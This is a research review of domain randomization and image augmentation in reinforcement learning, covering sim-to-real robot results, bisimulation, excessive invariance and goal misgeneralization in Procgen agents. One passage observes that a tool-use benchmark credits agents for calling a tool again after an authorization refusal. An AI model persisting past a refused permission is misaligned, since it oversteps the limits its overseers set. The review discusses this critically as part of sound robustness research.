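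Xu and colleagues' policies controlled a real robot arm that joined connectors, lifted a cube and put it in a box, and succeeded in 83 of 90 attempts. Half of those attempts included distractors, unfamiliar backgrounds or dim light. It's hard to credit the curriculum for this result because the researchers didn't test policies trained without it. Policies trained with the same settings but without the depth camera, which records distance instead of colour, succeeded in only 4 of 90 attempts. The researchers explain that these colour-only policies struggled to judge where the gripper was relative to its target.

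A designer can also fit the ranges to measurements of the real system. SimOpt updates the distribution after runs on the real robot, and DROPO fits it to a fixed log of past runs. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO transfers better than uniform ranges on standard benchmarks.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured how much badly chosen ranges reduce performance on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator stood in for reality. Its pendulum had a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5, which the agent's designers were assumed not to know, and their initial guess was 1 for both. The experiment varied how many runs on the "real" pendulum were used to estimate mass and length, and how widely training varied them around the estimate. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

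| Runs used for measurement | Settings in training | Return on the "real" pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | Within 50% of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | Anywhere from 0.3 to 3 | −749 |
| 10 | The measured estimate | −344 |

The range in the second row was too narrow. It stopped at 1.5, so the agent never trained with a mass of 2. The third row's range contained the true values, but the result was hardly better. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a single policy for the whole plausible range is mediocre on any particular pendulum, much like the robot that always pushes with a force of 2. They used standard soft actor-critic, whose policy normally has no memory. A policy with memory might have used the wide range better.

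When measurements were available, randomly varying the settings by 50% around the estimate lowered the return by 165 to 198. Without measurements, a wider range helped only when the initial guess was further from the truth, with a mass of 2.5 and a length of 2.

This was an easy case for measurement because both simulators used the same equations and only two numbers were unknown. A real robot has delays, loose joints and other properties that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide ranges to help more on real robots, and recommend measuring what can be measured and randomizing the rest.

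### What the theory guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as the best return possible in the real world minus the return that the policy earns there:

Gap(π) = V*_real(s₁) − V^π_real(s₁)

Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues bounded this gap for uniform randomization in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2022). They assume M candidate simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and a policy that can use the episode's history so far. If the simulators are different enough to tell apart, the gap grows no faster than M³ log(MH), where H is the number of steps in an episode. Fickinger and colleagues derived this slightly tighter version of the bound. If some simulators are nearly alike, the bound is √(M³H log(MH)).

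The argument for the first bound resembles the friction example. One possible policy starts by trying actions whose results differ between simulators, rules out the wrong simulators, and then does whatever is best in the one that remains. Its loss comes mainly from the time it spends identifying the right simulator. If that loss is at most B in every simulator, then the policy that randomization aims for, which has the best average return, also has an average loss of at most B. Losses can't be negative, so even if all of the loss falls in the one simulator that matches reality, it is at most M × B. B grows like M² log(MH), so the bound grows like M³ log(MH).

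The first bound is useful mainly for very long episodes. With ten simulators and 1,000 steps, M³ log(MH) is about 9,200 before any constants, but an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't lose more than 1,000. The bound also depends on memory. A robot that always pushes with a force of 2 loses 1 with every push, so its total loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

Fickinger and colleagues ask what happens when the designer fits the distribution to a log of the real system. Each of the N entries records a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method chooses a normal distribution over the settings, with mean μ and covariance Σ, that makes the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. It maximizes

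Σᵢ log E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)} [P_ξ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)],

where P_ξ is the probability of that next state in the simulator with settings ξ.

They prove that as the log grows, the fitted distribution's mean converges to the real settings and its spread shrinks to zero. They assume that the settings have known limits and that the simulator's probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with the settings. They also assume that every recorded outcome has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution, and that the log is informative enough to single out the real settings. Under these assumptions, the fitted distribution converges in probability, meaning that large errors become increasingly unlikely. With a further smoothness condition, it converges with probability one.

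With enough data, the method stops randomizing. That makes sense for friction in a single kitchen, which has one true value that the designer doesn't know. It would be a mistake for wall colour if the robot is meant for many kitchens, because wall colour differs between kitchens and a log from one kitchen doesn't show that variation.

The log also has to contain events that depend on the settings being fitted. If the robot never pushed anything, every value of friction fits the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fitted distribution then approaches the set of distributions that fit equally well, without settling on the true one. If no settings reproduce reality, it approaches whichever distributions fit best. Their convergence theorems don't establish how much data is enough, or how large a gap to expect from a policy trained on the fitted distribution.

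### Which settings helped a real robot

Earlier robot studies usually randomized many settings at once, which made it hard to tell which ones mattered. Jin and colleagues varied the settings separately. They used a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. They chose five tasks for a two-armed robot: pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles.

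For each task and each choice of randomized settings, they collected 100 demonstrations in simulation and trained a model to copy them. They used the objective from the start of this section, with copying error in place of return. They then tested the models, which had been trained without any real data, on a real robot in more than 10,000 trials. In these trials they changed the tablecloth, lighting, object or number of distractors, one at a time, and also moved the objects around. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks.

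| Randomized in simulation | Range | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7.2% |
| Distractors | Drawn from 731 objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | Colour, type, brightness and position | 12.9% |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | Up to 1 cm | 20.8% |
| Table height | Up to 3 cm up or down | 26.6% |
| All five | | 37.8% |

Varying the table height by a few centimetres helped more than varying the texture among 11,000 options. Height was the best single setting to vary on four tasks, but camera position was slightly better on the bottle task. The ranking might change if the settings were varied over different ranges, because a 3 cm change in height and a change in lighting have no common unit.

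Table height is task-relevant because a robot has to reach higher for a cup on a higher table. If every demonstration uses the same table, a model can learn to reach to a fixed height without using its visual input. Varying the height makes that strategy fail. This variation produced the largest gain of any single setting, and it did so by teaching the robot to use a feature rather than become invariant to it. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between the model's visual input and the robot's movements.

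Camera position, by contrast, is a nuisance feature, because moving the camera by a centimetre changes the image but not the movement the arms need to make. The real tests didn't deliberately vary the camera position or the table height. Randomizing them probably helped partly because the real set-up never quite matched the simulated one.

Varying appearance was more useful in combination with height. On the four tasks other than the bell, varying height, camera and background together gave 30.8%, compared with 24.1% for height alone. The bell result for that combination is unclear because it is 47.7% in the main results but 21.2% when calculated from the detailed counts. Those counts are identical to the ones for the bottles, which looks like a copying error.

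Even with everything randomized, the robot hit the block with the hammer in only 11.5% of trials, and never with distractors on the table.

Jin and colleagues also compared sampling new settings once per episode with sampling them at every simulation step. Sampling at every step raised average success from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for background. For lighting, it rose only from 12.9% to 13.7%, which is too small a change to mean much when each task's success rate was measured over a few hundred trials.

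They believe that constant change keeps the model from relying on a static scene. The greater variety of backgrounds may also help. With one draw per episode, 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 backgrounds. Drawing at every step gives thousands, because the demonstrations average between 85 and 313 steps, depending on the task. Jin and colleagues kept table height and distractors fixed within each episode because changing them partway through could make the planned movement wrong or impossible.

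Reinforcement learning helped even without randomization. It raised one version of the model from 5.6% success in real trials to 33.4% when the simulator was left unvaried during training, and to 42.8% when the simulator was randomized. The 33.4% is close to the 37.8% that imitation reached with all five settings randomized, although the two versions of the model produce their actions differently.

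More realistic images also helped, but realism beyond a moderate level added little. Realistic physics mattered less than realistic images, even though the unrealistic version cut gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and nearly eliminated friction. Jin and colleagues made fixed changes to the physics rather than randomizing it, so their ranking doesn't show how useful it would be to vary friction or mass.

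### Language agents that use tools

Domain randomization has also spread to agents without bodies. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply it to language models that carry out requests by calling software tools. They compiled 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a reported software failure or published research, and sorted them into four groups:

- **Observation:** typos in the request, or reworded requests and tool descriptions.
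- **Action:** an extra tool that has the same name as the right one or does a similar job.
- **Reward:** misleading information about tools, such as a name that suggests low cost when the description lists a high one.
- **Transition:** errors after the first call, such as a timeout.

Across 21 models, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Transition errors lowered it by about 30 points and misleading information by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

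Zhou and colleagues then took an existing reinforcement learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its roughly 4,000 training examples with disturbed ones from the first three groups. They left out transition errors to see whether training on the other groups would carry over to them.

Accuracy on disturbed requests rose to 46.3%, from 40.4% with the same recipe on clean examples, while accuracy on clean requests barely changed. Misleading information now lowered accuracy by 33 points instead of 45, but extra tools still lowered it by about 14. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell tools with the same name apart.

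The drop from transition errors shrank from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the model had never trained on them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. Among failed attempts, the model gave up without making another call in about 240, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428.

Training on one kind of disturbance improved accuracy on another, but less than training on that other kind directly. Training on only the observation and action groups raised accuracy on misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. All these tests used single requests, so they don't show what happens over a long task.

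Agents also shouldn't always learn to persist after an error. The transition errors include refusals for lack of authorization, and the benchmark gives full credit for calling the correct tool again after one, as it does after a timeout. An agent can often safely treat a timeout as noise, but a refused permission may mean that it should stop.

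## When does an imposed invariance erase something that matters?

An agent has an excessive invariance when it ignores a feature that matters to its task, such as the difference between a refused permission and a timeout. Image augmentation can cause this problem. A robot trained on randomly recoloured images may learn to ignore the colour of the wall, as intended, but also the red glow of a hot stove.

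### A causal account of safe changes

Mozifian and colleagues treat domain randomization and image augmentation as interventions, a term from causal inference for deliberately setting a variable instead of observing it vary. The visual domain randomization they study changes how the simulator renders the same state, for example by using a different wall or camera angle. Image augmentation changes the image after rendering. To define which interventions are safe, they use bisimulation, which groups states that offer the same rewards now and in the future.

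A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states sᵢ and sⱼ in the same group satisfy

R(sᵢ, a) = R(sⱼ, a) and P(G | sᵢ, a) = P(G | sⱼ, a)

for every action a and every group G. Here R is the immediate reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to some state in group G. Take two kitchens that differ only in wall colour. Each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same next situation, again apart from the wall, so the two states are bisimilar.

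Bisimilar states have the same optimal Q-value for every action, so swapping one for the other is an optimality-invariant transformation. However, states with the same optimal Q-values need not be bisimilar. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now is worth as much as a reward of 1 at the next step, but two states that differ in this way are not bisimilar because their immediate rewards differ.

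Exact bisimulation is also fragile. If the owner valued a glass mug at 0.99 and a ceramic one at 1, the two would fall into different groups. Researchers therefore often use a distance between states instead. For each action, they add the difference in reward to the difference in what happens next, and they take the largest total as the distance. The two mugs would then be close together.

In one of their two theorems, Mozifian and colleagues give conditions under which varying the environment can reveal what the reward depends on. If the state consists of separate variables, the reward is a weighted sum of them plus Gaussian noise, and training includes an intervention on every variable, then the variables that directly cause the reward are identifiable. This follows from an earlier result in causal inference by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen.

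Suppose the reward rises as the gripper gets closer to the mug, and in the training data the kitchen happens to be brighter when the gripper is close. Brightness then predicts reward. If the designer sets the brightness at random, it no longer predicts reward, but distance still does.

The assumptions are hard to meet. A reward of 1 for delivering a mug and 0 otherwise is not a weighted sum of positions and colours. A camera image also doesn't come with a list of variables, and a designer can't deliberately vary a variable nobody has thought of.

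Under the other theorem, an intervention is valid if the altered decision problem is bisimilar to the original. Mozifian and colleagues define "valid" as improving generalization, which makes the theorem too strong, because leaving the simulator unchanged produces a bisimilar problem but does not improve generalization. The theorem is better read as a claim that such changes are harmless.

Variations can be useful in training without passing the bisimilarity test. Mozifian and colleagues themselves suggest varying the mass of objects and using extreme friction, although both alter what the robot's actions do. Varying the table height helped Jin and colleagues' robot more than varying any other single setting, even though it changes how far the arm has to reach. Bisimilarity identifies features that an agent may safely ignore, but designers should sometimes vary other features too.

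### Testing the account on a robot arm

Mozifian and colleagues' method, IBIT (Intervention-based Invariant Transfer learning), combines both kinds of intervention with a training objective that explicitly encourages invariance. For each pair of images, it trains the encoder so that the distance between their encodings matches the difference in their predicted rewards plus a discounted difference in their predicted futures. Two images with different walls but the same predicted rewards and futures should therefore get the same encoding. A variant, IBIT-REx, also penalizes the model when its prediction errors are larger in some training environments than in others.

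They tested both versions on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, press a button, or open or close a window. Training varied the background's colour and the table's colour and texture. Over ten seeds, the two versions generally did better in unfamiliar scenes than DrQ or plain SAC trained with the same randomization. The exception was opening the window, where every method struggled.

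They then ran the best policy from each method ten times on a real arm. IBIT touched the target eight times, IBIT-REx seven times and DrQ five times. With so few trials, the differences could easily be due to chance.

The designers chose safe interventions in advance, keeping the appearance of the arm and the target the same. The experiments therefore test whether pushing for invariance helps once somebody knows what is irrelevant, but not whether the bisimulation criterion would catch a mistake about that.

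### The criterion needs the true reward

To check that a change is safe, a designer has to compare the reward R before and after it. In a video game, R is in the program. But a designer who is still learning the reward from people's judgements doesn't have the true R, so they can't use this criterion to show that a change is safe.

The current learned reward is a poor way to check whether an augmentation erases something people care about. If the reward was trained on recoloured images and now ignores colour, it will give every recoloured image the same score as the original. The check will pass even if people care about colour, because the training data kept their original comparison labels where recolouring should have changed them.

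People's judgements can still show that a change is unsafe. If the owner says the red mug is worth more than the blue one, that pair is enough to show that recolouring is unsafe. To show that recolouring is safe, the designer would need to know that no such pair exists.

Changing goals add a further difficulty, because bisimulation depends on the reward and therefore on the goal. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that receive a new goal for each task, and argues that learning a separate bisimulation for every possible goal would be inefficient.

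They instead train an encoder to give two images the same encoding if, and only if, both show the same underlying state. To get matching images, they repeat the same sequence of actions in several environments that look different. One part of the loss pulls the encodings of matching images together. A constant encoder would satisfy that part, so another part pushes the encodings of different states apart. On simulated arm tasks, this improved results by about 50% over earlier methods. But the designer still decides which differences between environments count as appearance, so if the environments differ in the colour of the mug, the encoder learns to discard that colour.

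Altering finished pictures also requires a condition that the theorem leaves implicit. Painting the whole image black doesn't change the kitchen's rewards or physics, so the underlying problem is the same, but the robot can no longer see anything. Han and colleagues assume that every observation determines the state it came from. To avoid erasure, it is enough to meet the weaker requirement that two states that require different actions never end up with the same altered picture.

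Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, use a different test, in which an altered step is valid if it could really happen and carries the reward it would earn. Applying this test also requires knowing the true reward. The test excludes most visual augmentation, which creates images no simulator would produce, such as a kitchen with a black square floating in it.

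### A red mug and a blue one

A small example shows how much an agent can lose. A robot picks up one of two mugs that stand side by side and differ only in hue. The red mug is on the left half the time. The robot earns 1 for the red mug and 0 for the blue one, so a robot that can see the colours can earn 1 every time.

A robot whose policy is fully invariant to hue behaves the same way in both arrangements. If it takes the left mug with probability p, its expected reward is

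½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Taking neither mug would earn 0, so the robot can expect at most 0.5. A larger network or more training wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the invariance itself.

The same thing happens in the critic. Suppose that the program swaps the two colours in half of the stored images and leaves the recorded actions and rewards alone. Taking the mug that looks red then appears to pay 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The critic looks for the estimate q that minimizes

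½(1 − q)² + ½(0 − q)²,

which is 0.5, with an error of 0.25 left over. To a designer watching the loss, this would look like a task with random rewards.

Methods such as SVEA reduce the harm by also training the critic on ordinary images. If half of the training images are ordinary and the program swaps the colours in half of the rest, the mug that looks red really is red 75% of the time. The critic values that mug at 0.75 and the other at 0.25, so the robot still takes the red mug and receives a reward of 1.

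The smaller gap can matter when colour competes with something else. Suppose the red mug is across the room, where fetching it carries a penalty of 0.6, and the blue one is within reach. After the penalty, the true value is 0.4 for the red mug and 0 for the blue one, but the critic estimates 0.15 and 0.25, so the robot takes the blue mug.

Recolouring the mugs in a simulator need not cause this problem, because the simulator can recalculate the reward. If the left mug changes from red to blue, picking it up gives a reward of 0, and the robot learns to look for red. Augmentation, by contrast, keeps the old reward for the new image. The simulator has no such advantage if a programmer has tied the reward to "mug number 1" instead of to the colour red.

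### What each kind of image change can erase

Training an agent to ignore image flips erases the distinction between left and right, just as color swaps erase the distinction between red and blue, unless the designer also flips the actions. Corrado and Hanna allow for this correction by letting an augmentation change the action and reward as well as the state. In one of their examples, an agent must reach a goal on a flat surface, and the augmentation moves the agent or rotates the agent and goal together. Doubling the data this way sped up learning more than collecting the same amount of extra real data.

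**Rotation** has a similar effect when the reward depends on a direction in the image, such as moving right. An agent that misjudges direction by 10 degrees still makes about 98% of the progress it would otherwise make, but at 90 degrees it makes none, and at 180 degrees it moves backwards.

Cropping can remove the goal from the image. An 84 × 84 pixel crop of a 100 × 100 pixel image can start at any of 17 horizontal positions. If a mug six pixels wide sits against the left edge, 11 of those positions cut it out entirely. The robot then trains on images that show no mug but carry the reward for picking one up. A mug within the central 68 × 68 pixels always stays in the crop. Small shifts are safer, because moving the image by up to four pixels leaves at least two pixels of the width of the mug at the edge visible.

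**Colour changes** can erase information the agent needs when colour marks the goal or signals a danger. When several objects are in view, randomly shifting the hue of the whole image removes less information than converting it to grayscale, because it preserves differences between the objects' hues that an agent could in principle learn to use. With a single object on a grey table, the agent has no other hue to compare it with.

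Cutout can cover small objects. A 20 × 20 patch placed at random in an 84 × 84 image completely hides a 6 × 6 mug near the middle about 5% of the time. The patch is usually easy to see, so the agent can learn that a black square may be hiding something. Cropping leaves no such mark, so an image with the mug cropped out may look exactly like one of a kitchen that never had a mug. Some algorithms try to protect important pixels from these changes, but they first have to identify those pixels.

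It is harder to say how often any of this has hurt a trained agent. Augmentation can lower an agent's return, as random convolution did on BigFish. *rQdia*, a draft preprint, adds a penalty that keeps the critic's estimates the same when the image shifts by a few pixels. Adding this penalty to DrQ lowered performance on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, and the method's developers couldn't explain why. On Atari, the method improved on the baseline in 18 of 26 games but not in the other eight.

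Augmentation can lower an agent's score by making training unstable, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the agent has lost information. With random convolution, SVEA did much better than DrQ on the robot arm in the training scene, which suggests that instability caused most of DrQ's drop in score there. But SVEA also trains on ordinary images, which would have reduced any loss of information too.

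### Classifiers that ignore too much

Researchers have studied excessive invariance more directly in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as too invariant if its output stays the same when an image changes enough that an oracle, such as a human judge, would put it in a different class.

To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into a long list of numbers and uses only some of them to choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They combined the numbers used for classification from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities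 as the first.

The reversible network was a competitive classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. A search for similar images also fooled ResNet-152, a much larger network that can't be run backwards, so the problem isn't limited to the reversible design.

In another experiment, a single pixel added to each picture of a handwritten digit identified the digit by its position. A standard network made no errors in training. Without the pixel, it got 74% of the digits wrong, not much better than the 90% expected from guessing. With a background texture that identified the digit in training but was random in the test, the error reached 88%. The network could have learned the shapes of the digits, but it could classify the training pictures without them.

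Jacobsen and colleagues blame these failures on the standard classification loss, which doesn't train a network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough. They added a term that penalizes the network for leaving information about the class in numbers it doesn't use for classification. This lowered the reversible network's error from 57% to 35% without the pixel, and from 74% to 60% with random textures. Since augmentation didn't cause these failures, checking the augmentations alone wouldn't rule out excessive invariance.

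To defend against tampering, some training methods make a classifier keep its answer under any pixel change below a fixed size. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that these classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's true class without altering the prediction. Some of those changes were smaller than the fixed size, so the designers were wrong to assume that every change that small was irrelevant to the class.

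### Harm that falls on a few classes

Ordinary augmentation can also do harm, much of it to particular classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength, the strongest of which could keep as little as 8% of the image. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered it on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

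If an augmentation changes what some training images should be labelled but keeps their old labels, a model that fits the augmented data perfectly provably differs from the true labelling. The amount of cropping that changes the correct label varies by class. Existing classifiers could still recognize some classes from 8% of the image, but their accuracy on others began to fall when about half of the image was gone.

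The harm can also carry over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks they had trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer to identify species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. For one species, cropping during the original training reduced accuracy from 70% to 30%. A robot that uses a pretrained encoder could suffer a similar loss because of augmentations its designer didn't choose.

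Unequal harm across classes does not always come from erased information. Balestriero and colleagues found similar effects with weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and does not alter the images. The effect of cropping also varied between networks. In 2.6% of classes, a statistical test rejected, at 99% confidence, the hypothesis that cropping had raised ResNet-50's accuracy. The figure was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

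Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that the original labels exaggerate the damage. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many photographs contain more than one of the listed objects. The researchers scored the networks again with labels that allow several correct answers. For the 50 classes that strong cropping had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. With the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders turned out to be highest under the strongest cropping.

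The new labels don't cover iNaturalist, and they don't remove every error on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions affecting the worst-hit classes into four types. About 16% were between classes that mean practically the same thing, 21% were between objects that often appear together, 53% were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

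Overlap between classes explains many of these errors. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping hurt, but accuracy on those classes still fell. Overlap explains this too, because leaving wheel images uncropped doesn't stop the network from learning the error from cropped images of cars.

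Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes that had attracted the most additional wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, down to 8% of the image | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild, down to 60% | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| Strong, but not on the classes it hurts | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
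| Strong, but reduced for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The last method recovered nearly half of what the worst-affected classes had lost compared with mild cropping, and it barely harmed the other classes. The same reasoning should apply to agents. Leaving colours unchanged in pictures of kitchens where colour matters won't protect the robot if recoloured pictures of other kitchens look just like those pictures.

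Later work extends the finding to other augmentations. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines methods that combine two training images into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that, in tests on five datasets, a training method limited how much augmentation widened the gap between the best and worst classes.

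### Why average scores hide the damage

In the table, going from mild to strong cropping costs the 50 worst-affected classes about 5.2 points and gains the other 950 about 2.5. The average still rises, because the losers are only 5% of the classes:

0.95 × 2.5 − 0.05 × 5.2 ≈ 2.1.

A designer who chooses the augmentation by average accuracy will choose strong cropping every time.

An agent's average return can also rise while the agent gets worse at the tasks where the erased feature matters. Suppose that colour matters in 5% of kitchens. A robot trained without recolouring succeeds in all of those and in 80% of the rest, for an average of 81%. With recolouring, its success rate falls to 50% in the kitchens where colour matters but rises to 85% in the others, so the average rises to about 83%.

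Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models class by class, including which wrong answers have become more common. For a robot, the equivalent would be to compare success in each kind of kitchen and count how often it brings each wrong object.

Even a detailed breakdown of test results won't reveal the loss if the test is based on the same assumption as the training. In the random-colour tests on Walker Walk, for example, colour never affects which movement is right, so an agent that could not distinguish hues at all could still get a perfect score. The test would reveal the problem only if it included cases where a red object and a blue one require different actions, and a designer who has assumed that colour is irrelevant has little reason to add them.

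## Does randomization keep agents from learning the wrong goal?

Randomization keeps an agent from learning the wrong goal only if it varies the feature that separates that goal from the intended one, and does so often enough to affect training. A robot trained to fetch mugs in kitchens where nothing else is ceramic may learn to fetch ceramic objects instead, and bring its owner a vase, even if the walls, lights and table heights varied widely during training.

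Varied training can even make goal misgeneralization possible. Langosco and colleagues argue that it requires training diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, along with a proxy goal that matches the intended goal in training but not later. An agent trained with too little variety tends to memorize sequences of actions, so it fails in a new place. If the proxy still matches the intended goal under randomization, the agent becomes more skilful, but training doesn't favor the intended goal over the proxy.

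### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' agent, which ran past a moved coin, was trained with PPO on 100,000 levels of CoinRun. The agent starts each level on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, but in the tests it was in a random place the agent could reach.

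CoinRun belongs to Procgen, whose levels vary so much that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. That variety didn't help here because the coin's position didn't vary.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often reduced it further. They counted an agent as misgeneralizing only if it reached the end without getting the coin, and tracked deaths and stuck agents separately. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, they also measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even agents that never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than this baseline implies, so the coin probably had some influence on them.

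Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it found moved coins only by accident. They also varied the coin's position within the last part of every training level, rather than placing it anywhere in a few levels. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% learned to collect coins throughout the level. The coin's position changed in steps of 10% of the level's length, so about two-thirds of those training levels had the coin short of the end.

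Langosco and colleagues also compared their own agent's critic's value estimates for 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. Correcting only the critic might therefore leave the agent pursuing the wrong goal.

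### Small variations and nearby proxies

A maze experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when many training levels distinguish it from the right one, if those levels aren't varied enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random inside a region around the corner, enlarging the region with each experiment. The mice did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

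Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the upper right corner rules out one wrong goal but leaves a similar one that still earns full reward. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of ten squares, including the corner, a mouse that goes to the exact corner and stays there misses it 90% of the time. But a mouse that goes to the upper right and then looks for cheese nearby always finds it.

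CoinRun may be easier because its levels run from left to right. An agent heading for the end passes through much of the level, and when a coin comes into view, it can apply what it learned about coins near the end. A mouse that heads for the wrong corner may never get near the cheese. Neither group tested this explanation.

In a third game, Keys and Chests, the proxy is a useful step towards the goal. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen and kept trying until the episode ended. Langosco and colleagues suggest that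 the agent prefers keys partly because it comes across them more often than it earns rewards, which makes collecting them easier to learn.

### Following a colour channel

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied why Langosco and colleagues' line-finding agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

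They noticed that the two objects had not been equally visible. The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The original agent's preference for the gem may therefore partly reflect the gem's greater visibility. To remove this difference in visibility, they used small mazes without dead ends and drew both objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference.

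When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The researchers explain this by how computers store colour. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can find a yellow line using the red values alone or the green values alone, and the reward doesn't favour either.

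Which colour channel an agent relies on affects how it responds to new objects. In the red channel, a yellow gem stands out and a green line doesn't, but in the green channel they are equally bright and differ only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line were relying mainly on green. When agents chose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. How much an agent preferred the green line accounted for about 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so colour channels explain much of the behaviour but not all of it.

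Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one both navigated very competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained and tested only a few agents would probably miss one like this.

The first 100 agents had trained with varied background textures, but most still followed colour. Only the background changed, so the line's colour and shape still always appeared together.

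### Which features need to vary?

Moving the coin helps because it creates distinguishing levels, in which running to the end earns less than collecting the coin. Repainting the background, changing the image's colours or shifting it by four pixels doesn't create such levels, because the coin stays at the end and the agent can still reach it by running right. However many altered copies of these levels the agent sees, running right earns at least as much reward as looking for the coin.

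Some augmentations could make the agent more likely to learn the wrong goal. If a random black square hides the coin in some training images but leaves the end wall visible, the recorded reward stays the same, so the wall becomes a more reliable sign of reward than the coin.

Colour changes can separate two goals if colour is the proxy. If the line had a random colour in each training maze, yellow would no longer predict reward, but shape still would. Training would then favour looking for lines. Randomizing the colour would be a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to find yellow things.

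Neither these studies nor the later work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly tests whether image augmentation prevents goal misgeneralization. The case against relying on crops and colour changes is based on reasoning about what those changes do, not on an experiment.

A high score on Procgen doesn't show that an agent has learned the right goal either. As Shah and colleagues note, CoinRun puts the coin at the right-hand end by default, so an agent that always runs right can do as well as one that looks for the coin. Raileanu and colleagues showed that augmentation helped their agents play better in new Procgen levels, but not which goal the agents had learned.

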